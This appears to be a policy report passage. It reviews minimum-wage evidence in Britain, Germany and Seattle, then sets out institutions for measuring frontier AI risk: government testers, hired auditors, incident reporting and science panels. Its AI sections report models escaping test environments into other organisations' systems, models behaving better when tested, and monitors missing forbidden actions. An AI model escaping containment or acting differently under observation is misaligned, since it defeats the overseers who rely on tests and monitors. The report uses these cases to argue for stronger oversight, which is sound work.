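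The evidence since 2020 is much less reliable. The pandemic closed many of the shops, pubs and restaurants that pay the minimum wage, so economists struggle to separate its effects from those of the law. It also reduced responses to the Labour Force Survey, the main source of employment data, which probably undercounted people in work. In *Criteria for increasing the National Living Wage target* (2026), the Low Pay Commission says it has no robust estimate of what happened to jobs as the minimum wage rose from 60 per cent to two-thirds of median earnings.

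In April 2025 employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, went up at the same time as the minimum wage, which made it harder to isolate the wage's effect. Hospitality employment has fallen by more than 70,000 from a peak of 3.5 million in June 2023, but employers blame weak consumer spending and the tax as well as the minimum wage. The commission judged in 2025 that recent increases in the adult rate had not significantly reduced employment. As evidence, it noted that areas with more minimum wage jobs had generally seen smaller falls in employment.

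#### Younger workers

The government wants 18- to 20-year-olds to receive the adult minimum wage. Their own minimum rose 26 per cent, from £8.60 in April 2024 to £10.85 in April 2026, while the job market for young workers weakened. The number of young people not in work, education or training passed one million in 2026, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Targeted subsidies, rather than wasteful tax breaks, are needed for firms*.

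Employers had cut hiring much more than they had increased dismissals, which hurts young people most because they are more likely to be looking for a first job. The timing also makes the minimum wage look responsible, but the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, found that reversing the youth increases would have only a limited effect on employment. It also warned in *Take a chance on me* (2026) that further increases could do more harm in a weak labour market.

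The government changed the instruction in March 2026, when Kyle (2026), in *Letter from Peter Kyle to Low Pay Commission*, gave the members full flexibility over when to bring the youth rate into line, with priority for young people's job prospects. In October they recommended a pause. They had found little evidence that the earlier increases had cut youth employment, but did not take this as proof that more large ones would be safe. Nye Cominetti of the Resolution Foundation supports the decision for the same reason, arguing in *It’s good to be flexible* (2026) that nobody can say whether the minimum wage is to blame and that the risk isn't worth taking.

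#### Better records

Some of this uncertainty comes from decisions about data. The commission gets data on hourly pay once a year, from an April survey whose results arrive about six months later. Tax records show employment and pay every month but not hours. The tax authority had planned to make employers report hours, which would have shown almost immediately whether they were cutting shifts. It dropped the plan in January 2025, and the commission has asked it to reconsider. The commission also lacks detailed data on profits, prices and investment, even though employers most often respond to a higher minimum by accepting lower profits or charging more. More intense work and lost breaks are even harder to measure.

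### The search for criteria

In August 2025 the government asked what criteria the economy would have to meet before the target could rise above two-thirds of median pay. The members replied in June 2026 that the evidence doesn't support any thresholds of this kind, such as a minimum rate of growth or a maximum rate of unemployment.

The government had already made its 2020 target for the minimum wage conditional on "sustained economic growth", which the commission took to mean growth of 1 per cent a year. The commission later advised the government to replace this test with a broader one. Growth and productivity were weak between 2015 and 2020, yet the minimum wage rose without clear damage to jobs.

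Employment might seem a better guide, but it leads to a different difficulty:

| Five-year period | Expected rise in employment | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2020 | 0.9 million | 1.9 million |
| 2026 to 2031 | 1.1 million | Not yet known |

If a forecast of 900,000 new jobs was enough to justify the first target, the current forecast of 1.1 million justifies another. But the policy may have succeeded because employment grew by twice as much as expected, and people who lost one job could find another. In that case, 1.1 million might be too few. The evidence fits both possibilities equally well. To choose between them, economists would need to see a similar minimum wage increase fail when fewer jobs were being created, and Britain has no clear example.

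Other countries can't supply the missing evidence on higher minimum wages. Among the advanced economies most like Britain's, only France and New Zealand have a higher minimum wage relative to the median wage, and neither plans another large increase.

#### 352 scenarios

The commission instead modelled 352 scenarios for what might happen by 2029. They combine 11 levels of the bite, from 65 to 75 per cent, with four elasticities, two minimum ages for the adult rate and four assumptions about spillovers, which are the raises employers give to people paid just above the minimum.

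The next table shows the change in jobs for workers aged 21 and over, compared with leaving the bite at two-thirds. The commission published the figures for an elasticity of −0.15. The other rows are approximate because they scale those figures in proportion to the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Source | Bite of 70% | Bite of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.47 | British study of 2015–2019 | +160,000 to +210,000 | +390,000 to +520,000 |
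| −0.15 | Median of Dube's international collection | −50,000 to −67,000 | −123,000 to −165,000 |
| −0.17 | Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2015–2019 | −60,000 to −80,000 | −140,000 to −190,000 |
| −0.72 | Update of the first study, for 2019–2025 | −240,000 to −320,000 | −590,000 to −790,000 |

The commission puts most weight on the middle two rows. On those figures, a bite of 70 per cent would lead to about as many job losses as the OBR expected from each of the earlier targets. The commission thinks the pandemic, not the minimum wage, explains most of the −0.72. That is plausible, because the same method gives +0.47 for a period when employers were hiring rapidly, so it may be measuring the state of the economy in both periods. But −0.72 is the only one of the four estimates that covers the rise to two-thirds, so a cautious minister has a reason not to ignore it.

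Extending the adult rate to workers aged 18 to 20 would shift some of the risk of job losses onto them. Younger workers earn less, so including them lowers the median and therefore the minimum wage needed to reach a given bite. With a bite of 70 per cent and an elasticity of −0.15, the loss among workers aged 21 and over would fall to between 12,000 and 29,000 jobs. Workers aged 18 to 20 would lose about 14,000 jobs, or about 23,000 if their employment is as sensitive to wages as the international studies of young people suggest.

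#### The appetite for risk

The Low Pay Commission concluded that, since nobody can know how large an increase the economy will absorb, "what really matters is the Government's risk appetite". This correctly leaves the choice between higher pay and safer jobs to elected politicians, but they cannot choose a rate from their risk appetite alone. Suppose a minister will accept losing up to 100,000 jobs among workers aged 21 and over. With an elasticity of −0.15, she could choose a bite of 71 per cent under any of the assumptions about spillovers. With −0.72, she would have to stop at 67 per cent, barely above the present level. She still has to decide which elasticity to believe, or how much she would regret choosing the wrong one.

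### A number or a judgement

The commission thinks two kinds of remit work in practice: one that sets a numerical target for the bite, and one that states the aim in words and lets the members judge how far to raise the minimum wage.

A target tells employers roughly what they will have to pay in future years, which helps them price long contracts. It also encourages the body that recommends the minimum to propose rates that nobody has tried. A body that recommends only what the evidence supports will seldom do so, because the evidence about a higher rate comes from trying it. The members doubt that the minimum would be as high today without the two targets.

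But to hit a target, the commission has to forecast median pay a year or more ahead, and an error in the pay data can directly change the legal minimum wage. According to Cominetti, this happened in 2025, after the national statistics office changed its pay survey in a way that brought in more high earners. Measured pay rose, and because the commission's remit was rigid, the minimum wage went up by more than it otherwise would have, in the same month that payroll tax rose.

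A similar surprise came in October 2026, when new figures showed that median hourly pay had risen by 5.9 per cent in a year. In the spring the commission had expected to need a minimum wage of £13.18 to keep the bite at two-thirds. It now needed £13.44, which meant raising the minimum wage by 5.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *UK National Living Wage to Rise 3.9% to £13.21, Below LPC Benchmark* (2026). Other data showed average earnings growing by only 3.7 per cent, and vacancies were at their lowest since 2014, outside the pandemic. The government had by then made two-thirds a "key reference point" instead of a requirement, so the members could recommend a rise of 3.9 per cent.

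The economist Ryan Bourne had argued that British minimum wage policy was on autopilot. In *When the Minimum Wage Rises, the Young and the Economy Pay* (2026), he warned that governments find such policies politically toxic to reverse. The October decision shows that the commission can slow the increases, though it hasn't yet had to reverse one. It expects even the smaller increase to exceed inflation, and the 26 per cent rise for younger workers remains in place.

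A government can also combine the two kinds of remit. It could treat two-thirds as a floor and let the commission decide when to exceed it, or set a higher target with no date. The second option would suit a government that wants to learn from each step, since it sets a direction without forcing an increase in a bad year, but employers would be less able to plan.

### When the two sides stop agreeing

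Germany's minimum wage commission has a chair, three voting members each from employers and unions, and two academic members who cannot vote. It normally sets increases for two years at a time. In 2022 parliament bypassed it and raised the minimum to €12. The following year the chair proposed much smaller steps, to €12.41 and then €12.82. The employers voted for them, the unions voted against, and the chair broke the tie in favor. The unions publicly rejected the result, and politicians began campaigning for €15.

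In 2025 the commission adopted new rules that directed it towards 60 per cent of median pay, then agreed unanimously on €13.90 for 2026 and €14.60 for 2027. The shared reference point may have helped them agree, although both sides also knew that parliament might overrule them again.

### Seattle's two answers

Seattle raised its minimum wage from $9.47 to as much as $11 in April 2015 and as much as $13 in January 2016. The city council had commissioned a team at the University of Washington to study the effects. In June 2017 that team reported that the second increase had cut hours in low-wage jobs by about 9 per cent and raised hourly pay by only about 3 per cent. Those figures imply that total pay in those jobs fell by about 6 per cent. The team put the loss at $125 a month for the average low-wage worker.

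Six days earlier, Michael Reich and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, had reported that pay in Seattle's restaurants had risen and employment had not fallen.

| | University of Washington | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs studied | All industries, but only jobs paying under $19 an hour | Food services, at every level of pay |
| Data | State payroll records, including hours | A public census of jobs and pay, without hours |
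| Main gap | Most businesses with several sites, which employ nearly 40% of the state's workers | Every other industry, and any cut in hours |
| Comparison | A weighted blend of other areas in Washington State | A weighted blend of counties in Washington and other states |
| Result | Hours down about 9% | No detectable loss of jobs |

The results conflict less than the headlines suggested. When the Washington team looked at restaurant jobs at every level of pay, it also found no effect on employment. Most of the dispute was about whether to study restaurants or low-wage jobs.

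Each choice had a weakness. The Berkeley team could not see whether restaurants had cut people's shifts. The Washington team could mistake a raise for a lost job. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs that pay under $19, and a booming economy raises the pay in 90 of them above $19. The number of jobs under $19 has fallen by 9 per cent, but nobody has lost work. The comparison areas correct for this only if they are booming too, and Seattle was growing unusually fast. Ben Zipperer and John Schmitt of the Economic Policy Institute made this objection at once.

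The Washington team later followed individual workers and reported in 2018 that those who already had low-wage jobs gained $8 to $12 a week on average. All of the gain went to the more experienced half, and fewer newcomers found low-wage work. When the original study appeared in a journal in 2022, the team acknowledged that its method of counting low-wage hours probably overstated the loss, but it still found that less experienced workers had lost hours.

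By then, both sides of the public debate had long since settled into their positions. *Seattle Weekly* had reported in 2017 that the mayor's office sent Reich a draft of the Washington study for comment before its release. Reich, who had also co-written a report for the mayor's advisory committee before the law passed, sent the office a critical response. Critics accused the city of seeking a more favorable study after seeing the results of the one it had funded. The Berkeley team's findings were in line with its earlier research and could be right whatever the mayor's motives. But the order of events gave each side an excuse to dismiss the other's study.

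### What to settle before the results arrive

Seattle learned more from two teams' studies than it would have from either alone, because each covered something the other missed. The city's mistake was not deciding how to compare the studies before people knew which answer they preferred.

Legislators should first name the **outcome** they care about most, such as the total earnings of low-wage workers, and list the others evaluators must report, including hours and the hiring of newcomers. They should also say how large a loss would lead them to slow the next increase. If the legislature wants to act at a 2 per cent loss but a study can't detect one smaller than 5 per cent, a finding of "no significant effect" won't rule out a loss large enough to act on.

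Evaluators should have equal **access to data**. Washington's records on hours were confidential, so the Berkeley team could not rerun the other team's analysis to see how much of the result depended on the $19 cutoff. A law can open such records to every approved evaluator on the same terms. It can also require the collection of any missing records to begin before the first increase.

The teams should publish their method in advance, including which areas they will compare and how they will treat large chains. They can test it on a year in which the minimum wage didn't change. If the method shows a 5 per cent loss in that year, it will also show false losses later. The teams may still depart from the plan for a good reason, but readers will know that they did.

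Finally, the law should say who reports, to whom and when. Both teams could submit their results on the same day to a body that neither the mayor nor the council controls. They could also write a joint statement explaining where and why their estimates differ. If the sponsor sees a draft early, everyone else with a stake in the results should see it early too.

Dube gave the British government similar advice in 2019. His review supported a higher target but recommended a clear mandate to "implement, evaluate and recalibrate", along with better data.

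### The conditions for learning this way

Revision works best in small steps, because an increase that proves one percentage point too high does limited harm before the next review. South Korea raised its minimum wage by 29 per cent over 2018 and 2019, and the OECD found that employment growth slowed even though the government introduced five sets of measures to help small firms. Increases have been smaller since then.

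The commission also has to be able to see the effects, and small increases make that harder. Forecasters expect average pay in Britain to grow by 3.3 per cent in 2027, so a 3.9 per cent increase in the minimum wage would raise the relative pay of minimum wage workers by about 0.6 per cent. With an elasticity of −0.17, employment among the 2.3 million workers affected would fall by about 0.1 per cent, or some 2,300 jobs. No survey could detect a change that small next to the 70,000 jobs that hospitality has lost for several reasons. The commission can learn about jobs only from the combined effect of many increases, and only if other shocks don't hide it. So a year without obvious damage is weak evidence that the next increase is safe.

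Revising a rule as results come in works only if its errors can be reversed. New Zealand's minimum wage rose rapidly until a new government took office in 2023, and in 2025 it rose by only 1.5 per cent. Small increases like that can correct a rate that is too high, but they can't restore the first job a teenager has already missed out on, so the youth rate calls for more caution than the adult one. Later revisions to a rule could not reverse an AI catastrophe at all.

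The last condition is that organised groups can bargain for the people affected and expect to bargain again. A union that accepts a small increase in a weak year can ask for more when hiring recovers, as long as it trusts the employers and the government to follow the procedure. Seattle's evaluators were researchers defending separate studies, with no such bargaining relationship and no authority to settle on a wage.

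## Building institutions to measure frontier AI risk

Britain's Low Pay Commission can revise the minimum wage because statisticians measure jobs and pay every year. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the danger from frontier AI, so governments that want to learn about it need institutions to measure it. Most of these institutions are less than four years old, and in 2026 both companies and governments showed how easily they can cut such institutions off.

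| Institution | What goes in | What comes out | Does it need prior agreement on the size of the risk? | How others can capture or starve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing body | Models, often before release | Test results for officials, sometimes for the public | Not to run a test, only to call a result acceptable | Developers withhold models; ministers cut funds or stop publication |
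| Outside evaluator or verification organisation | Access to models, records and staff | A report to the developer, sometimes a public one | Only if it must judge whether the risk is acceptable | The developer chooses it, pays it and limits what it sees |
| Incident reporting | Developers' accounts of what went wrong | Counts and causes | No | Companies look less hard or report less |
| Whistleblower protection | What employees know | Early warnings | No | Dismissal, or secrecy rules that cover everything |
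| Scientific panel | Published research | A summary for governments | No, if it can record disagreement | Members leave out disputed findings; developers supply the data |

Engineers and air-pollution scientists faced similar problems decades earlier, and both groups began measuring while people still disputed how large the danger was.

### Reactor safety after 1975

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants. No accident at an American plant had killed members of the public, so his team had no past disasters to count. It instead combined the chances of smaller failures, an approach called probabilistic risk assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the result, the Reactor Safety Study, in October 1975.

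The team began with an event such as a broken pipe and asked at each stage whether the next safety system would work. For each system they then listed the stuck valves, power cuts and human mistakes that could disable it. In a made-up plant, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the cooling pump fails one time in 100 and so does its backup. The chance of losing all cooling is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million a year

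This assumes that the pumps fail independently. If one in ten failures of the main pump has a cause that also disables the backup, the chance that both fail is about ten times as high. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables, and the fire disabled several safety systems at once.

The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary made the bolder claim that a hundred reactors were about as likely as meteors to kill a thousand people, with a chance of roughly one in a million a year.

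In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but concluded that its margins of error were "greatly understated". The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. It also thought the summary described the study poorly and was easy to misuse. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

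Two months later, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. At the study's estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5 per cent, so the accident was evidence against the estimate but did not refute it. The study's ranking of weak points was more useful than its estimate of the total risk, because it showed that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

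The NRC afterwards relied more on the ranking. In 1986 it adopted safety goals, which limit the risk from a plant to 0.1 per cent of the risk people already face. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the goal for someone living within a mile of a plant was about 1 in 2 million. For deaths from cancer within ten miles, the same calculation gave about 1 in 500,000. The commissioners could agree on how dangerous a reactor was allowed to be without agreeing on how dangerous reactors were. They then asked each plant to look for its own weaknesses. In 1990 the NRC published a new study of five plants that gave ranges and showed how much of them came from expert judgement.

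A government could set a goal of this kind for AI before anyone can show whether a model meets it. Even the 2022 superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk, spread evenly over the years, is about 100 times the NRC's accident goal. A legislator who accepts that estimate would have to explain why she tolerates more risk from AI than from a reactor, though the comparison doesn't show whether the estimate is right.

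Rasmussen's method of measuring risk is harder to copy. Valves fail often enough for engineers to know the failure rate, and inspection doesn't change how a valve behaves. Some of an AI developer's defences can be measured in the same way. Testers can measure how often a sealed test environment leaks or a monitor misses a forbidden action, and combine the results as Rasmussen did. But no such failure rates exist for the goals that a model acquires in training, and a model may behave better when it is being tested.

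### Air pollution and the Health Effects Institute

In 1993 researchers at Harvard reported on 8,111 adults they had followed in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that death rates were 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A second study, of more than 550,000 people in 151 areas, found a 17 per cent difference. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied heavily on both when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

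Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused to publish it because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Opponents reasonably said that nobody should regulate based on figures they couldn't check. The researchers suspected, also reasonably, that hostile consultants would keep reanalyzing the data until the result disappeared.

The two sides could turn to the Health Effects Institute. The EPA and the motor industry had set it up in 1980 and funded it equally, so neither could easily claim that the other controlled it. The institute chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which worked on the data in confidence. One expert panel oversaw the work and a separate panel critiqued the result.

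Krewski's team, which published its results in 2000, first checked samples of the original records and repeated the calculations. They got 28 per cent compared with Harvard's 26, and 18 per cent compared with the larger study's 17. Then they tried other reasonable methods, most of which also showed a link between pollution and death. But the link was stronger among people with less education, and in the larger study it weakened when the analysts accounted for sulphur dioxide.

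Both sides had agreed that the re-analysis should check the original researchers' calculations, and after it was hard to claim that they had miscalculated. Opponents of regulation instead disputed whether particles caused the deaths and objected that the data were secret. A House committee subpoenaed the data in 2013, and in January 2021 the EPA issued a rule that gave less weight to studies with private data. A federal court threw out the rule within weeks.

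A similar arrangement could help with AI, where the confidential material is a developer's test logs instead of medical histories. Suppose a developer concludes that a model gives novices little help with biological weapons. A jointly funded institute could take the logs in confidence, have a new team rescore them, and publish how much the conclusion depends on the method. Krewski's team took about three years, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete, so the institute would have to have its contracts, security clearances and data formats ready before the dispute began.

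### Government testers

CAISI, the American testing body, depends on developers to hand over models voluntarily. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them.

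A month later, CAISI stopped publishing its model assessments. White House officials had told it to stop while they carried out the president's new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order allows 30 days for testing, down from 90 in an earlier draft (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). The White House finished a framework for that testing in August but has not published it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

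CAISI has also lost two directors. The White House removed one in April after four days, and his successor resigned within months. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) adds that officials at the centre, which now has "Super Intelligence" in its name, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the request anonymously. Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings, while others think being close to the president might bring it money and attention.

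Good tests may not matter if nobody has to consider the results. CAISI seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government forced it off the market in June, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. (Transformer puts the ratio at almost six to one because it also counts a federal loan. Both figures imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.) A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, the bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million. But he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say what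 the work would cost.

Britain's AI Security Institute has produced more visible results with its funding than CAISI has. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute had tested over 30 models by late 2025, though its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says it had until then shared its results mainly with the government and the companies.

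The institute's weakness is that Britain has no major frontier developer. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave nobody outside the United States access. Three weeks later the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep more new models from the institute until American officials had tested them (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In October the British AI minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement is (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

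The American body has access to the models but lacks money and independence, while the British body is funded but could lose its access. A treaty or statute that guaranteed both bodies access and required them to publish would make it harder for a single government to suppress their results.

### Auditors that developers hire

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, leaves most of the checking to the companies. It describes four layers: internal controls on a model, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding.

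On 3 December the administration and the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed on dates for the next steps. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date (quoted in Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

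The auditors will therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against. They may end up helping to write the standards and then judging whether the company meets them. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology made a related criticism of a proposed federal framework, saying that it presented obligations as a list when they had to be met in order, and that it left their prerequisites unstated.

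The auditors have no deadline, either. Anthropic launched two models three weeks apart in September, so an audit that takes three months would describe products the company has already replaced. Some members of Congress want continuous independent evaluation instead, according to AP.

#### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and can also limit what evaluators see or stop using them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that letting companies choose and pay their auditors can distort the results. Factories there hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some factories to have randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and had their readings occasionally rechecked. Those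 auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

Drafters could apply this to the independent verification organisations that the federal FRONTIER Act would license. The regulator could assign each developer an organisation at random, instead of letting the developer choose, and pay it from a levy on all developers. There would have to be enough organisations for random assignment to work, and the one assigned would need people who understand the developer's systems. Unlike a smokestack reading, a judgement about whether a safeguard is adequate often has no right answer that a second inspector can check, so rechecking would work best on the parts of an audit that another team can repeat.

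Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that administration officials also distrust many evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Assuring him that evaluators are honest won't help much, but giving a sceptical team the same logs and asking it to repeat the test might, as it did for air pollution.

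#### RAND's Delphi study

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 American experts rated 11 kinds of legal and policy measure for RAND over three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts doubted that most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and their doubts about feasibility grew with each round. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks most highly. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and restrictions on particular actors among the least promising.

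A legislator should treat this as a useful warning, but not as conclusive. The panel was small, with 24 people, and they answered well over a year before the Hugging Face break-in. Feasibility has changed since then. Illinois now requires audits, and OpenAI has endorsed the ones in the FRONTIER Act. That was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside review, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A low feasibility rating is also weak evidence about whether a measure would work if enacted.

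The experts' preference for disclosure has held up better. Romanosky and colleagues suggest structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued for testing a model in good faith. Neither requires an estimate of the risk, or for a majority in Congress to agree on one.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on people inside a company to explain the material they examine. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let researchers from two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. The researchers' report in late August revealed the scale of the attack, and they called their investigation "brief". In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation.

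OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also says it agrees with the recommendations the three made in a letter after they left, and remains committed to outside evaluators.

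The researchers say the reasons are pretexts. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, says a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in the post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

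Balesni says the company told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. METR declined to comment to NPR, whose report KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

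Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A company has good reasons to control its secrets, especially when others want to steal its models, and an employee who is inconvenient to the company may also have broken a rule. But the effect on evaluators may be the same whoever is right. An engineer who sees the company's main contact for an outside investigation leave in this way, with no public explanation of what he did wrong, will probably share less with the next investigators.

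Existing whistleblower law may not cover disclosures to outside evaluators. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to investigate. If the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The law does not list evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so an employee who tells an evaluator too much has weaker protection than one who goes to the attorney general.

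Legislators could close the gap without deciding who was right about OpenAI. A law could require the developer and the evaluator to agree in writing, before an investigation starts, on which records the evaluator may see and which employees may discuss them. A court or an arbitrator could then check any later accusation of oversharing against that agreement. The law could also require written reasons for dismissing anyone named in the agreement.

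### Incident reports

In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems from a test environment. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. Ranking the companies by the number of incidents they disclosed would be a mistake.

Suppose two developers each run 10 million agent sessions and each has eight break-ins. One reviews half of its sessions and finds about four. The other reviews one session in 20 and will probably find none. The more careful developer looks worse, which gives both a reason to review less. A reporting law should therefore require each developer to disclose how many sessions it ran and what share were reviewed, along with the break-ins it found.

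Aviation dealt differently with the incentive to stay silent. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before analysing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The regulator doesn't run the system, so pilots have less reason to fear it. This is close to the disclosure incentives that RAND's experts liked, and it suits near misses. A law should exclude developers that have concealed a serious breach, because a report from them wouldn't justify waiving the penalty.

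Serious accidents need to be investigated as well as reported. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a plane crash without the airline's consent, whereas METR and Redwood had to rely on an invitation. An AI investigation board could work without taking a view on the chance of catastrophe, as long as it had the power to collect logs before a company deleted or overwrote them.

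### Whether capability tests measure risk

Most findings from testing bodies are about capability. Critics such as Jackson and colleagues object that capability is a source of risk, not a measure of it.

The Hugging Face breach supports them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the breach in a brief, which it announced on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel describes three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. A capability test covers only the second. The panel's immediate lesson was about the environment, because somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity.

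Tests can also miss rare failures. If an agent completes 3,000 test runs without trying to escape, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it tries in fewer than about one run in 1,000. A company that runs a million sessions a day could still see about 1,000 attempts a day. To rule out more than one a day with the same confidence, testers would need about 3 million runs without an attempt, each realistic enough that the model couldn't distinguish it from real use.

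Testers may also be measuring the wrong thing. Sayash Kapoor, who has argued against using extinction probabilities in policy, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, so they would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

Defenders of the tests can reply that capability results are an input to estimates of risk, even though they don't measure risk themselves. Rasmussen likewise needed data from valve tests to estimate the risk of a meltdown. Capability results can also settle some questions alone. If a model can't carry out a necessary step in making a pathogen, it can't help anyone with that step, so evaluators don't need to estimate terrorists' intentions to rule out that help.

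That second reply works well for weak models but less well as models improve. In 2025 several developers could no longer rely on it for biological weapons. The reliability of a negative result also depends on how hard the testers tried, since a better prompt or more computing power might have brought out the ability.

Officials shouldn't read a capability score as a level of danger, as the critics point out, so testing bodies should keep the existing tests and add others. They can try to break out of a developer's sealed environment, plant forbidden actions to see how many the monitors catch, and watch what agents do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Whoever publishes a result should state which of the panel's three conditions it covers, so that if a developer has evidence only on capability, legislators know to ask about the other two.

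### Panels that summarise the science

The *International AI Safety Report* began after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its writers issued an interim update in October 2025 because, they said, one report a year couldn't keep up with the field. Over 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, with advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

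The UN General Assembly created a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026, and the brief on the Hugging Face breach is the panel's first on a single issue. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026).

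The July report calls methods for evaluating AI underdeveloped and the institutions that could assess risks independently "embryonic". The September brief draws only cautious conclusions from one incident. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control.

#### How they record dissent

A panel is most useful to a legislator facing divided experts if it explains why they disagree. The UK government's published principles for the *International AI Safety Report* require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The UN panel's mandate also covers both consensus and disagreement.

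The UN panel mostly reported what its members agreed on. The July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, one of the two chairs, told reporters that the panel had required broad scientific agreement before including a finding (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). This rule protects the panel from accusations of alarmism. But if 22 of the 40 members thought a danger serious and 18 thought it negligible, the report might leave it out, and readers could not tell whether the members had disagreed about it or never discussed it.

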